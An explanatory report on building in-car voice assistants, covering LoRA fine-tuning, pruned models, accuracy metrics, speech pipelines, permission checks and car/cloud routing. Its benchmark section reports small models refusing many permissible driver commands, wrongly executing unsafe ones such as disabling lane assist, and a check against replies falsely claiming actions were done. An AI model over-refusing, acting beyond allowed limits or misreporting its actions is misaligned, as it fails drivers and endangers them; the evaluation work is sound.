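Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A common setup needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because it stores the weight, its latest correction and running averages of past corrections. For Phi-4-mini that comes to about 61 GB, not counting the memory used to process text.

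LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, needs much less. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. If W is a table of 3,072 × 3,072 original weights, LoRA adds the product of two narrow tables:

W_new = W + s × B × A

B has 3,072 rows and r columns, A has r rows and 3,072 columns, and s is a fixed number that scales the addition. The Mercedes-Benz engineers set r, the rank, to 96. For a table of this size, LoRA trains 2 × 3,072 × 96 = 589,824 weights instead of 9,437,184, or about 6 per cent. With a rank of 16, another common choice, it would train 1 per cent.

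After training, engineers can add the product of the two LoRA matrices to the original weights, so the finished model runs no slower than the original. They can also keep the matrices in a separate file, which would let a carmaker store one copy of Phi-4-mini plus a small LoRA file for each model range or brand.

LoRA makes this training possible on modest hardware. *Talk to Me, Jarvis* (2026) used a variant that stores the original weights at 4 bits to adapt a 7-billion-parameter model to racecar commands, and considers the method practical on a laptop with a graphics processor. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 97.6 per cent. *VoiceAlign* (2026) reports a similar gain, from 8.1 to 90.6 per cent exact match, for a model with only 270 million parameters that rewrites ordinary requests as commands for existing voice-control software. The gains are so large partly because a model does badly before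 this training, when it has never seen the required format. Both tasks were narrow, and both studies relied at least partly on synthetic commands.

### The Mercedes-Benz study

In January 2025, the Mercedes-Benz engineers reported running Phi-3-mini on the main processor of a head unit, the computer that runs a car's central screen. They used no graphics processor or other accelerator. The head unit is much less powerful than DRIVE AGX, so they had to shrink the model as well as train it.

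The researchers generated 25,000 commands, spread evenly over the functions. To make the commands resemble speech, they based some of the teacher's instructions on common questions from users. One command was "Warm up my seat and set the mood to Malibu Sunset". The correct response set the driver's seat heating to 3, selected the colour program and added a short message explaining the changes. Another 500 commands were for impossible actions, such as teleporting the car to Hawaii, and the correct response was a polite refusal.

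The engineers also added eight special tokens to the vocabulary, one for each function. A name like `set_ambient_light_color_program` would otherwise take several tokens, and the model might misspell it. At 11 tokens per second, saving six tokens shortens the wait by about half a second. However, the model must learn each new token from examples, so adding a ninth function would require more fine-tuning. A model that reads function definitions in its prompt can at least attempt a new function immediately.

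The engineers shrank Phi-3-mini by removing the block of eight consecutive layers that changed its input least, as measured by the angle between the vector representing a token before and after each block. This left 24 of the 32 layers and 2.8 billion of the 3.8 billion parameters. They then made a version with 1.8 billion parameters by narrowing the remaining layers, removing the parts that were least active on sample text.

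After pruning, the models struggled to write coherent sentences. Brief training on web text restored their grammar but very little of their factual knowledge. The engineers therefore trained the 2.8-billion-parameter version on another 15 billion tokens, then taught it again to follow instructions. They made the smallest version from this retrained model.

The function-call training was much smaller. If each of the 25,000 commands and its response came to 100 tokens, one pass would cover 2.5 million tokens, several thousand times fewer. FEV did not need to prune Phi-4-mini to fit it on DRIVE AGX. If it skipped that step, it also avoided the most compute-intensive part of the training, which would help explain how it finished a demonstration in a few weeks.

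The engineers compressed the trained models to 4 bits per weight and obtained these results:

| Parameters and training method | Exact-match accuracy | General knowledge (MMLU) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion, LoRA | 0.86 | 0.66 | 6.8 |
| 2.8 billion, LoRA | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.4 |
| 2.8 billion, full fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.51 | 9.4 |
| 1.8 billion, LoRA | 0.86 | 0.32 | 11.0 |
| 1.8 billion, full fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.35 | 11.0 |

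MMLU is a set of exam questions with four possible answers each, so guessing scores about 0.25. The original Phi-3-mini scored 0.70. The smallest version had therefore lost most of its general knowledge, but it operated the car's functions about as well as the largest version.

Pruning caused most of this damage. Function-call training lowered the pruned models' MMLU scores by less than half a percentage point when the versions before and after training were compared in the same 4-bit format. A carmaker could accept the loss if it only wants the local model to control vehicle functions, but it should avoid heavy pruning if it also wants the model to answer questions when the cloud is unavailable.

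The differences in exact-match accuracy are too small to show which version or training method is best. The study doesn't give the number of test commands, and even with 500 of them, a gap of two points could easily be due to chance. LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning on both pruned models, so there is little reason to use the method that needs more computing resources.

The speeds are low for a voice assistant. At 11 tokens per second, a 30-token response takes 2.7 seconds, and the unpruned model would need 4.4 seconds. Qwen3-4B would need about a third of a second on NVIDIA's Thor hardware. The smallest model also used the equivalent of four of the head unit's seven processor cores while generating a response. The engineers considered this acceptable because the load lasts only as long as it takes to generate the response.

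The most encouraging comparison is with Mercedes-Benz's production speech system, which reaches 0.75. The new models would make roughly half as many errors if the two figures come from comparable tests, but the study does not establish that they do. It describes the production figure only as covering "various vehicle functions", while the language models chose from eight functions, one of which only displays a message. If the production figure comes from real drivers talking in their cars, that system faced a harder test than a model reading clean, synthetic text.

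Another automotive comparison, *Can LLMs Resolve Entity Conflicts in Domain Specific NLU Pipelines?* (2026), reports that the best LoRA-trained model scored 78.9 per cent, barely above the existing rule-based system's 78.6 per cent. The model reached that score only with seven worked examples in its prompt, which take time to process. A well-maintained rule-based system can evidently be hard to outperform on the requests its engineers prepared it for.

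### FEV's earlier model

FEV appears to have trained a similar model before announcing its work with Microsoft. *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Auto-FunctionCaller*, which baslak published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B for car commands in English and German. Its model card cites *Systematic Deployment of Small Language Models to Edge Devices*, which FEV.io, FEV's software brand, contributed to the spring 2025 congress of the Society of Automotive Engineers of Japan as paper 20255372. FEV's announcement doesn't mention the model.

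The developers trained the model on synthetic data and tested it on 2,074 samples. It reached 84.1 per cent exact-match accuracy, with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, and an average component accuracy of 93.5 per cent. These results are close to those of Mercedes-Benz, although the tests were different. At 4-bit precision, the model takes up just under 1 GB.

The model generated 10.3 tokens per second on a computer that the model card does not identify, and it took 0.43 seconds per instruction. At that speed, it could generate only four or five tokens per instruction, so either its output format is very compact or the two figures measure different things.

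The card also gives the model's average confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answers, as 90 per cent, so the model was somewhat overconfident. If a car is meant to ask "Did you mean the rear window?" whenever the model is unsure, an overconfident model will make it ask too rarely.

The developers intend the model for comfort and infotainment functions and rule out safety-critical ones such as braking and steering. Its licence also forbids commercial use. The most useful result FEV could now publish is Phi-4-mini's score on the same 2,074 samples, which would show how much better, if at all, a model with more than twice as many parameters performs.

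### What exact match measures

Suppose a driver says "seat heating on full, and make the lights ocean blue". With the Mercedes-Benz definitions, the correct calls are:

`set_seat_heating_intensity(seat_position="FRONT_LEFT", intensity=3)`
`set_ambient_light_color_program(color_program="OceanBlue")`

If the model writes 2 instead of 3, it still gets both functions and two of the three settings right. With each function and setting counted as one component, it scores four out of five, or 80 per cent, but its exact-match score for this command is zero.

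Longer commands fail more often because the model has to get more components right. If it gets each component right 93.5 per cent of the time, and errors occur independently, it will get a command with five components entirely right only about 71 per cent of the time (0.935⁵). A test made up mostly of short commands will overstate how well the model works for drivers who combine several requests.

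Exact match can also be too strict. *Extending FunctionGemma* reports 76.5 per cent for its trained model, which scored zero on phone calls and emails because it always left out an optional setting that the phone would have filled in correctly. When the researchers stopped counting harmless omissions like this one as errors, the score rose to 100 per cent. That seems too generous, since the looser rule lets the model leave out any optional setting, including the body of a text message. Elsewhere, the same researchers estimate that filling in default values would raise accuracy to about 84 per cent.

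Vague requests are hard to score by exact match, which accepts only the answer in the test data. For "It's stuffy here, can you do something?", one of the Mercedes-Benz models turned the driver's fan to 3, but a setting of 2 or an open window might have worked just as well. Developers can list several acceptable answers or have people judge the result.

Reporting several scores together is more informative. Microsoft's *Evaluate Small Language Model Function Calling using the Azure AI Evaluation SDK* (2026) does this with Phi-4-mini-instruct, checking whether software can read the output, whether the named functions exist, and whether the calls match the expected ones exactly. A low first score indicates a formatting problem. If only the last score is low, the model formats the calls correctly but picks the wrong functions or settings. The exact-match check also requires the calls to be in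 the expected order, so setting the lights before the seat heating would count as an error if the reverse order was expected, even though the driver would barely notice.

For a driver who gives 20 commands a day, 86 per cent accuracy means:

20 × (1 − 0.86) = 2.8 errors a day

At 86 per cent accuracy, a driver who gives 20 commands a day has about a 5 per cent chance (0.86²⁰) of a day without any error. At the production system's 75 per cent, the driver would see an average of five errors a day. To average less than one, the system needs an accuracy above 95 per cent. Some of the errors would be trivial, such as seat heating set one level too low. People also tend to repeat the same few commands, so one driver might never see an error while another has to deal with the car misunderstanding the same request every morning.

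### How training goes wrong

A model can do well on held-out synthetic commands but much worse with real drivers. The held-out commands usually come from the same teacher model as the training data, so they have the same vocabulary and tidy sentences. Real people hesitate, correct themselves ("twenty, no, twenty-two") and leave out words. A large gap between the model's scores on synthetic and recorded commands is a sign of this problem, but developers can see it only if they collect some recordings.

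*MAC-SLU* (Peng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used more than 20,000 transcribed commands from real car cabins in China. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B identified the driver's intentions in 90.9 per cent of the tests but got every detail right in only 60.7 per cent. The second figure fell to 47.2 per cent when the model worked from the output of a speech recognizer that got 3.6 per cent of characters wrong.

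These scores are much lower than Mercedes-Benz's partly because the test used real phrasing, but also because it covered 81 intentions and 192 kinds of detail, and marked "window" wrong where the label was "car window". Even so, a carmaker should not expect a model that scores 86 per cent on synthetic text to do as well on the road.

Generating more examples of the same kind may not help. In *Domain-Specific Query Understanding for Automotive Applications*, Motiyani, Kumar and Kasturi (2026) studied car repair queries, where small differences in wording matter. "Replace brake pads" is a request for a list of parts, while "How to replace brake pads" is a request for instructions. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 6,285 examples, all but 216 of them synthetic, and its output became less consistent.

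Dividing the task between two models gave better results. A much smaller model, trained on an average of 133 handwritten examples, identified the type of request, and the larger model only filled in the details. A car's system also has to distinguish between types of request, such as the command "turn on the fog lights" and the question "how do I turn on the fog lights?"

A model trained on too few impossible requests acts too readily. Such requests made up 2 per cent of the Mercedes-Benz data, and the study gives no separate score for them. They may be much more common in practice. In Peng and colleagues' data, 28 per cent of utterances had no intention attached, though some of these were probably commands that the original system had failed to understand. Developers should therefore report how often a model acts when it should do nothing, as Kovalenko and Redchych did for Phi-4-mini, because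 a good overall average can hide these errors.

Requests about teleporting are also too easy. A driver is more likely to ask for a massage function that this version of the car lacks, or to say "open the window" without specifying which. Greenstein and colleagues create incomplete requests by writing a full function call and then leaving a required setting out of the user's sentence. A model trained on these can learn to ask for the missing information instead of guessing. The researchers also include functions closely related to the request but wrong for it, which are better practice than obviously irrelevant ones. The permission check has to decide separately whether a possible action, such as opening a door while the car is moving, is allowed.

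Fine-tuning on a few functions can also make a model worse at others. A version of FunctionGemma that Google trained on seven phone functions scored 17.2 per cent on the 15 functions in *Extending FunctionGemma*, while the version without that training scored 29.3 per cent. The phone-trained version had probably learned to answer almost every request with one of those seven functions.

Training on both sets together largely solved the problem. The combined model scored 76.5 per cent on the new functions and 82.3 per cent on Google's, though Google's specialist model had scored 90.3 per cent on Google's functions. A carmaker that adds a function should therefore retrain the model on the old and new examples together and retest every function.

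Languages need separate scores as well. If 90 per cent of test commands are in English and the rest are in German, a model that gets 90 per cent right in English but only 60 per cent right in German still scores 87 per cent overall. The choice of base model also affects accuracy. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned five models to work directly from Mandarin speech. Phi-4-multimodal, a close relative of FEV's model, was the least accurate, with 38 per cent of commands fully correct. The best, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, reached 57 per cent.

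Accents affect a text-only model like Phi-4-mini indirectly, through the speech recognizer's mistakes. If a recognizer often mishears Bavarian or Scottish drivers, the model receives garbled sentences unlike those in its training data. Developers can add such sentences to the training examples, but they need recordings of those drivers to find out which mistakes the recognizer makes.

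## Connecting speech and gestures to the vehicle, and limiting what the model may do

Phi-4-mini reads and writes only text. It needs other models to turn speech and gestures into text, and other software to operate the car. That software should also decide which of the model's function calls to carry out, because a call can match the driver's request exactly and still be dangerous. In a 2026 test, all five language models approved some actions they should have held back. The one closest to Phi-4-mini in size also refused many harmless requests. FEV has said very little about this part of its system.

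### From the microphone to the reply

Suppose a driver on a motorway at night says "turn off the reading light". The microphones pick up the command along with tyre noise, music and conversation. A small program checks the sound for a wake word, so that the larger models run only when someone addresses the car. The car doesn't respond if the program misses the wake word, and if the program mistakes a line from the radio for it, the system treats whatever comes next as a command.

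Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. Some of the delay comes from working out whether the driver has finished speaking. People pause in the middle of sentences, so a recognizer that stops after a fifth of a second of silence will cut some commands short. Waiting for half a second adds that much to every response, which is longer than the 0.36 seconds a model of Phi-4-mini's size should need to write a 30-token command on Thor.

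Even a good speech recognizer gets many commands wrong. At the 3.6 per cent character error rate in Peng and colleagues' tests, 31 per cent of ten-character commands would contain at least one error if errors were independent (1 − 0.964¹⁰). In practice errors cluster, which lowers that share, and some are harmless. A language model can often make sense of a garbled word, but it can't recover when the recognizer replaces "reading light" with "headlight", because both commands are equally plausible.

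The language model turns the text into a function call, such as `set_light(light="reading", state="off")`. It may choose the wrong function or setting, as the Mercedes-Benz models did for roughly one command in seven. The permission check then compares the call with a set of rules. This takes almost no time unless the driver has to confirm the action, which can add several seconds.

A call that passes the check goes to the vehicle interface, the software that passes instructions to the controllers for lights, windows and other equipment. Errors can still occur here. If the lighting software groups several lamps, a correct call could switch off more lamps than the driver asked for. A controller may also fail to respond.

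Finally, a text-to-speech model reads out a reply. The reply should depend on what the controller reports, or the car may say that the light is off while it is still on. With a dashboard configurator, the driver can see the result on the screen, so a spoken reply is mainly useful for asking the driver a question or explaining that a request can't be carried out.

The racecar assistant in *Talk to Me, Jarvis* has nearly all these parts, and they run without the internet. After the wake phrase "Hey Jarvis!", it uses a small English-only version of OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe the operator's words and a fine-tuned Mistral 7B to choose a command. It then asks the operator to confirm the command. A base station runs its own safety checks and sends the command to the car only after the operator confirms. Developers recorded the most common replies in advance to save time.

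The paper's average delay of 1.39 seconds covers only the language model's step. The operator also has to wait for transcription and the spoken question, then answer it. The 97.6 per cent accuracy comes from written test commands, so it does not include speech recognition errors. Any response time or accuracy figure that FEV publishes will need to be checked for similar omissions.

### Separate models or a single multimodal one

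Gestures enter the system separately from speech, through a camera that films the cabin and a vision model that identifies the movement. If the set of gestures is fixed, each one can trigger a function directly, without a language model. For example, a swipe to the left might always bring up the next screen.

Gestures that accompany speech are harder to handle. If a driver points at a window and says "open that one", the transcript doesn't show which window. The vision model has to supply this as text, perhaps "driver points to rear left window", and other software has to match it to the right moment in the sentence. Drivers also move their hands when they talk to passengers, so the system must ignore most of what the camera records.

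Phi-4-multimodal combines much of this in one model. Microsoft started with the same language model as Phi-4-mini and added components that convert sound and images into a form it can process, along with LoRA weights for each kind of input. The combined model has 5.6 billion parameters and takes up about 11 GB at 16 bits, compared with 7.6 GB for Phi-4-mini. It still produces only text, so a car would need the same permission check, vehicle interface and text-to-speech model.

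A model that works directly from speech avoids a separate recognizer's mistakes, which can matter more than the model's size. In Peng and colleagues' Mandarin tests, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B got more commands fully right from speech than the much larger Qwen3-8B did from a recognizer's transcript. But Phi-4-multimodal did worse than both, so FEV might not have gained by choosing it. The ranking might differ in German or English.

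Separate models also have practical advantages. Engineers can read the transcript to see whether the recognizer or the language model caused an error. They can also replace the recognizer to add a language without retraining the language model. This fits FEV's description of its AI functions as modular services. But a transcript leaves out information such as who spoke and from which seat, and the permission check may need both. The recognizer, or software alongside it, has to pass that information on separately.

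Strasdat names only the language model, though the announcement also gives two-way communication between the vehicle and the people in it as a wider goal. NVIDIA's guide to in-car assistants is much more specific about the other parts:

| Part | FEV | *Talk to Me, Jarvis* | NVIDIA's guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Not named | Whisper | Nemotron speech models |
| Language model | Phi-4-mini-instruct | Mistral 7B | Nemotron and other supported models |
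| Gestures | Not named | None | Cabin cameras with vision language models |
| Permission check | Not described | Confirmation, then checks at the base station | Software that limits what the assistant may change |
| Spoken reply | Not described | Coqui | Magpie |

Other companies are building similar systems. Bosch's *AI in the car* describes a cockpit computer that uses NVIDIA's Nemotron models for speech and reasoning, and supports vision language models. *Pi-talk* (Makki, Tarokh and colleagues, 2025) presents a small multimodal model for conversation in vehicles that runs entirely on local hardware.

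FEV may have built most of these parts already. Its dashboard demonstration accepted spoken commands, so it must have used some kind of speech recognition. But FEV has not reported a demonstration of gesture control, and without details of the vision model, readers cannot judge how close that feature is to working.

### Why understanding a command is not enough

Lane assist steers gently to keep a car between the lines. A model with a suitable function can easily write the correct call for "turn off lane assist", but carrying it out at motorway speed may be unsafe. The speech recognizer may have transcribed the words incorrectly, a child in the back may have spoken, or the driver may not realize that the car will stop correcting its course. It is safer to have the driver press the button.

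The right response to a request can also depend on who is speaking and how fast the car is moving, which the words themselves don't convey. If the driver asks to unlock the doors while the car is parked, the system should normally do it. At motorway speed, it should refuse. If a passenger asks while the car is parked, it might ask for confirmation first.

Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Action*, built a benchmark for this decision. Each of its 202 scenarios gives a written command, the speaker's role, the state of the vehicle and the functions available. It also says whether the system has verified the speaker's identity and whether the voice might be a recording. The model has to choose one of seven decisions:

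| Decision | When it applies | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | The command is clear, safe, authorized and possible | 41 |
| Refuse | The action is unsafe, or the speaker may not request it | 57 |
| Clarify | The command is ambiguous or incomplete | 20 |
| Require confirmation | The action may be acceptable, but someone should confirm it first | 20 |
| Require manual control | The driver should use the physical or built-in controls | 20 |
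| Emergency response | The situation suggests a medical, safety or driving emergency | 16 |
| No tool call | The car has no function for the request | 28 |

The researchers compared the models' choices with their own reference decisions. For lane assist at motorway speed, the reference decision is manual control. All five models received the same written policy, which explains when each decision applies and which rule has priority. They tested two small Llama models on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory and used three larger models through the internet:

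| Model | Agreement with reference decisions | Wrong executions | Permissible commands refused | Correct on manual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 3.7% | 41.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 13.7% | 2.4% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 1.2% | 0% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 1.9% | 0% | 80% |

A wrong execution means the model chose to act when it should have done something else. The percentages refer to the 161 scenarios in which immediate execution was wrong, so the large models made two or three such errors each, the 3B model six, and the 8B model 22. The differences in agreement among the three large models were not statistically significant.

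The 3B model wrongly executed fewer commands than the 8B model, but it also correctly executed only 12 of the 41 commands it should have carried out. It refused 17 and sent others to the wrong category. It never chose confirmation or manual control when either was right, and it missed half of the emergencies. A driver would find it almost useless, and it would still sometimes act when it shouldn't.

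Better instructions solved only part of this problem. When the researchers gave the 3B model general advice about vehicle safety instead of the detailed policy, it made no wrong executions but refused every permissible command. Its 28.2 per cent agreement matched the score of a program that always refuses. Given only the list of decisions, it refused 37 of the 41 permissible commands and made three wrong executions. The detailed policy made the model more useful but increased wrong executions from three to six.

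The large models also had trouble with the middle ground between acting and refusing. GPT-4o missed a quarter of the commands that needed clarification. Even Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best on manual control, got three of those 20 scenarios wrong. In most of their mistakes, the two models confused decisions that would not have led to immediate action, such as refusing when they should have asked a question. These mistakes are annoying but much less serious than disabling a safety system. The researchers' measure of wrong executions does not account for severity, so opening a window counts the same as switching off lane assist.

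The benchmark included neither Phi-4-mini nor any fine-tuned model, so it can't show how well FEV's model would do. Llama 3.2 3B is the closest in size, and in Microsoft's own tests it was better than Phi-4-mini at function calling. Its poor result on the benchmark suggests that a model can be good at writing function calls but poor at deciding whether to make them. Fine-tuning on examples of all seven decisions would probably help a lot, given how much small models gained from training on other narrow tasks, but the examples would need to cover many combinations of speaker, speed and function.

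The scenarios are easier than real driving because they assume a perfect transcript and correct information about the speaker. But they are also harder, because four-fifths of them call for something other than immediate execution, whereas most requests in a car are for things like music and temperature. Afroze and colleagues therefore warn against reading their error rates as accident rates. They also assigned the reference decisions themselves, and other experts might disagree with some.

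Even so, a small error rate adds up across many cars. Suppose 100,000 drivers each give 20 commands a day, and one command in a thousand is something the car should not do immediately. That makes 2,000 such commands a day. Cars would wrongly carry out about 24 of them at GPT-4o's error rate of 1.2 per cent, and about 274 at the 8B model's rate.

### Putting the rules in ordinary code

The remedy Afroze and colleagues recommend is a separate layer of software that checks every call before anything in the car moves. The model can propose an action, but only this layer can pass it on to the vehicle interface. For lane assist, the rule might be:

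`if function == "set_lane_assist" and state == "off" and speed > 0: require_manual_control`

Such a rule gives the same answer every time, however the driver phrases the request. It also protects against the model's mistakes. If the driver asks for quieter music and the model produces a call to switch off lane assist, the rule still blocks the call.

A complete check first confirms that the function exists and that every setting is an allowed value. It then checks who is speaking and whether that person may use the function. Next it reads the car's speed, gear and other relevant conditions, which must come from the vehicle's own systems because the model might invent or misread them. Finally, it carries out the call, blocks it, or asks for confirmation. If no rule covers a function, the safe default is to block it.

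The simplest protection is to leave a function out of the voice system. The model card for what appears to be an earlier FEV model, for example, rules out safety-critical uses such as braking and steering. This works well for brakes, but a carmaker would probably not want to exclude doors, windows and lights, because controlling them by voice is useful and is dangerous only in certain situations.

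A crash in China shows what can happen without such a rule. According to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026), a voice command switched off the headlights of a moving Lynk & Co Z20 on the night of 25 February 2026. The driver had asked the car to turn off the reading light, Global Times reports. Attempts to switch the headlights back on failed, and the car hit a guardrail.

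Lynk & Co apologized and sent out a software update the next day. Drivers can now turn the headlights off only by hand while the car is moving. The benchmark applies the same rule to lane assist, and it works whether the fault is in the recognizer, the language model or the lighting software. Global Times attributes the problem to "linkage" in the lighting system, so the assistant may have understood the request correctly.

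The crash also shows that a rule should treat switching headlights off differently from switching them on. A voice command should still be able to switch them on, because that is nearly always safe, whereas switching them off at night can be dangerous. Lynk & Co may not be the only maker with this problem. Owners tested cars from other brands and found signs of similar faults, according to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*.

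FEV's dashboard configurator needs such rules too, even though it changes only a screen. "Hide the speed" is a reasonable request in a parked car but not on the road. A driver should never be able to cover a brake warning with a larger music panel. FEV may well have built in limits like these, but it has not mentioned any.

If the permission check runs in the same program as the language model, a crash or a bad update could disable both. NVIDIA's operating system for Thor can run several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers on the same chip. A carmaker could put the assistant in one and the permission check in another, and give only the check access to the vehicle's controls.

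### What the 2026 systems gained

Two entries in a 2026 competition tested how much moving policy into code helps. The competition used *CAR-bench*, a simulated in-car assistant with written rules about windows, lights, navigation and other functions. Each system attempted each of 30 hidden tasks three times, and its main score was the share of tasks it completed correctly all three times.

*Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026) builds the rules into the functions that the model can call. The model writes a short program, and each function it calls checks the relevant rules before acting. If the air conditioning is on, for example, opening a window more than 25 per cent requires confirmation. The software stores the exact call, asks the driver, and carries out that same call after a "yes", so the model cannot change the settings in between.

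This system won its track of the competition. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, it completed 18 tasks (60.0 per cent) in all three attempts, compared with four (13.3 per cent) for the organizers' basic system using the same model. Matveev also changed how the model planned its actions, handled missing information and recovered from badly formatted output, so the improvement did not come from the rules alone.

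Matveev's system and the runner-up each succeeded in 57 of 90 attempts, but Matveev's was more consistent. It solved 20 tasks at least once and 18 every time, while the runner-up solved 23 at least once but only 15 every time. Matveev attributes this consistency to rules written in code, which the model doesn't have to work out again on each attempt. Consistency matters to drivers because a function should work every time they use it.

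In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026) tried to automate writing the rules. A language model translates the written policy into rules that software can run. The assistant then drafts its actions, and the software computes the state the car would be in afterwards and sends back any violations for correction.

Under one of their rules, the car must close every window that is more than 20 per cent open when the air conditioning comes on. Suppose the driver's window is 25 per cent open, the front passenger's is fully open, and the rear windows are at 0 and 10 per cent. If the assistant proposes only to switch on the air conditioning, the software returns the two missing calls, one for each front window. The software also checks what the assistant tells the driver, and sends back a reply such as "I have closed all windows" for correction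 if no call has closed them.

The system scored only slightly higher than the organizers' basic system, completing 53.3 per cent of the tasks all three times, compared with 50.0 per cent. The difference is one task in 30 and could easily be due to chance. The system also solved 24 tasks at least once, while the basic system solved 20. But each turn took 19.2 seconds, compared with 3.2 for the basic system, which is too long for a driver to wait for a simple request such as closing a window.

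Additional calls to language models, which revise the drafts and judge uncertain cases, probably took most of the extra time. A computer can compare a speed or a window position with a limit in a tiny fraction of a second. A carmaker also knows its rules years before the car goes on sale, so its engineers can write and review them by hand. Matveev's approach therefore looks more suitable for a car, although both systems used models far larger than Phi-4-mini and neither operated a real vehicle.

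### What the rules cannot catch

Matveev proposes that a rule belongs in code if it always gives the same answer once the facts are known. "No high beams while the fog lights are on" meets this test, but "Ask when the request is unclear" does not, because someone or something has to judge whether the request is unclear.

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) found that even leading models were correct on every attempt for fewer than half of the ambiguous tasks, mainly because they acted too soon. Bouchekir and colleagues' system also struggled with ambiguity. It was reliable on only 40 per cent of the ambiguous tasks, compared with 70 per cent of those that tested whether it admitted what it couldn't do. Software could verify that the assistant had asked a question and received a "yes", but not whether it should have asked.

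A permission check also lets through actions that are allowed but unwanted. If a driver asks for heat in the back and the model warms the front passenger's seat, it has misinterpreted the request without breaking any rule. Rules can limit the harm from such errors, but only better recognition and training can make them less frequent.

A good rule can also fail when its inputs are wrong. If the system identifies a child's voice as the driver's, it applies the driver's permissions. A faulty sensor could cause the software to treat an open window as closed. Some emergencies are also hard to express as conditions. "I can't feel my left arm" doesn't mention a vehicle function, and only a model that understands the sentence can recognize that the driver may need help.

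Asking for confirmation catches some of these mistakes, because a driver who hears "Turn off the headlights?" will usually say no. The system in *Talk to Me, Jarvis* asks before carrying out every command, which makes sense for a racecar that accepts only a handful of them. In an ordinary car, 20 questions a day would become tiresome, and drivers might start saying yes without listening. It would be better to ask only before actions that are risky or hard to undo.

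## Dividing the work between car and cloud, and the cost of each

FEV expects carmakers to combine a language model in the car with a larger one in the cloud. The strongest argument for the local model is that it keeps working without a signal. FEV also promises lower backend costs, but at late-2026 prices a small cloud model can handle a year of one driver's commands for about a dollar. That saving would not cover the cost of an extra computer in the car, but it may be worthwhile if the car already has a computer with enough spare capacity.

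### Three jobs for the local model

According to Strasdat, the local model's role is to handle simple commands, take over from the cloud when the connection fails, and gradually supplement or replace cloud functions.

Using the in-car model only as a backup saves almost nothing, because the cloud model still answers every request while the car is connected, and the carmaker pays for both models. Handling simple commands in the car removes them from the cloud bill. Replacing cloud functions could save more, but only where a small model works well enough that drivers don't notice the change.

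Drivers would also have little chance to learn what a backup can't do, because they would use it only in tunnels, underground car parks and remote areas. A request that usually works might fail there for no visible reason.

Which job suits the model depends on its accuracy. Suppose that a cloud model carries out 95 per cent of commands correctly, that a local model manages 86 per cent (as in the Mercedes-Benz study), and that the car has no usable connection for 2 per cent of commands. The first and last of these figures are assumptions. The results would be:

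- Local model alone: 86 per cent
- Cloud model alone: 0.98 × 95 = 93.1 per cent
- Cloud model with local backup: 93.1 + 0.02 × 86 = 94.8 per cent

On these numbers, the local model is a useful backup, but trying it first for every command would be a poor choice. Trying it first works well if other software can pick out the commands it handles reliably and send the rest to the cloud.

### How a hybrid system routes a request

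The software that makes this choice is called a router. The simplest kind follows a fixed list that keeps requests about windows and lights in the car and sends requests about restaurants to the cloud. Engineers can predict exactly what it will do, but it has the same weakness as older rule-based voice systems.

Another kind of router sends a request to the cloud when the local model assigns its own answer a probability below a set threshold. This works only if the probabilities are realistic. What appears to be FEV's earlier car model was somewhat overconfident, so a router that relied on its probabilities would keep too many difficult requests in the car. Developers can correct for this by setting the threshold using commands they held back from training.

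The local model can also make the choice directly, with the cloud listed as a function it can call. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2025), in *Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management*, built a phone assistant for Samsung this way. It can answer the user, call a function on the phone, or pass the task to a cloud model. They trained the function-calling model xLAM-2 3B on synthetic conversations. Each conversation included 10 to 14 available functions, among them the cloud and several unrelated to the task.

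They then tested it on 406 tasks with functions it had not seen in training. They measured its performance with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model calls functions it doesn't need or misses ones it needs. Training raised the score from 0.41 to 1.00 on tasks that belonged entirely in the cloud, and from 0.57 to 0.88 on tasks that needed both the phone and the cloud.

The mixed tasks became much harder when the simulated user was less helpful. In the first test, the language model playing the user readily supplied any missing details. In the second, a different model played the user and gave information only when asked. In that test, the trained assistant still scored 0.94 on pure cloud tasks but only 0.63 on mixed ones, where it called about half of the functions it needed.

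Requests that need both the car and the cloud are common in the assistants carmakers want. In NVIDIA's example, a conversation about a trip uses the car's own navigation, a cloud service that finds restaurants and scenic spots, and a local source of information about the destination. "Make the speed bigger" needs none of these, so routing should be easy for a dashboard configurator, but it will become harder as FEV moves on to broader functions. FEV has not described its router.

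### Giving the cloud enough context

If a driver has just set a destination and asks for "somewhere to eat near there", the cloud model needs the destination. NVIDIA warns that an assistant becomes frustrating if it asks for something the user has already said. Information also has to travel from the cloud to the car. For example, a cloud service with access to the driver's calendar may detect an important upcoming meeting, which is a good reason for the car to hold back unimportant messages.

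The easiest method is to send the whole conversation with every request, but this gets expensive. At $8 per million input tokens, the price of a leading cloud model, a history of 10,000 tokens adds 8 cents to each request. The provider also receives everything people in the car have said to the assistant. Even if the model runs in the car, a long history takes up memory. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that 10,000 to 20,000 tokens occupied between 500 MB and 1 GB on a Samsung Galaxy S25. Phi-4-mini would need more than twice as much for the same text.

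Their solution is to keep short notes. After each exchange, a small set of LoRA weights makes the model write down only what it may need later, such as the user's goal, exact values, finished steps and recurring errors. The software adds each note to the end of the list and never rewrites earlier ones, so the model can reuse the keys and values already calculated for them.

The notes grew 10 to 25 times more slowly than the full conversation, with no loss of accuracy on the mixed tasks. With the helpful user, the assistant scored 0.89 with notes and 0.88 with the full conversation. With the less helpful user, it scored 0.73 with notes and 0.63 with the full conversation, perhaps because a small model can easily lose track of a long conversation.

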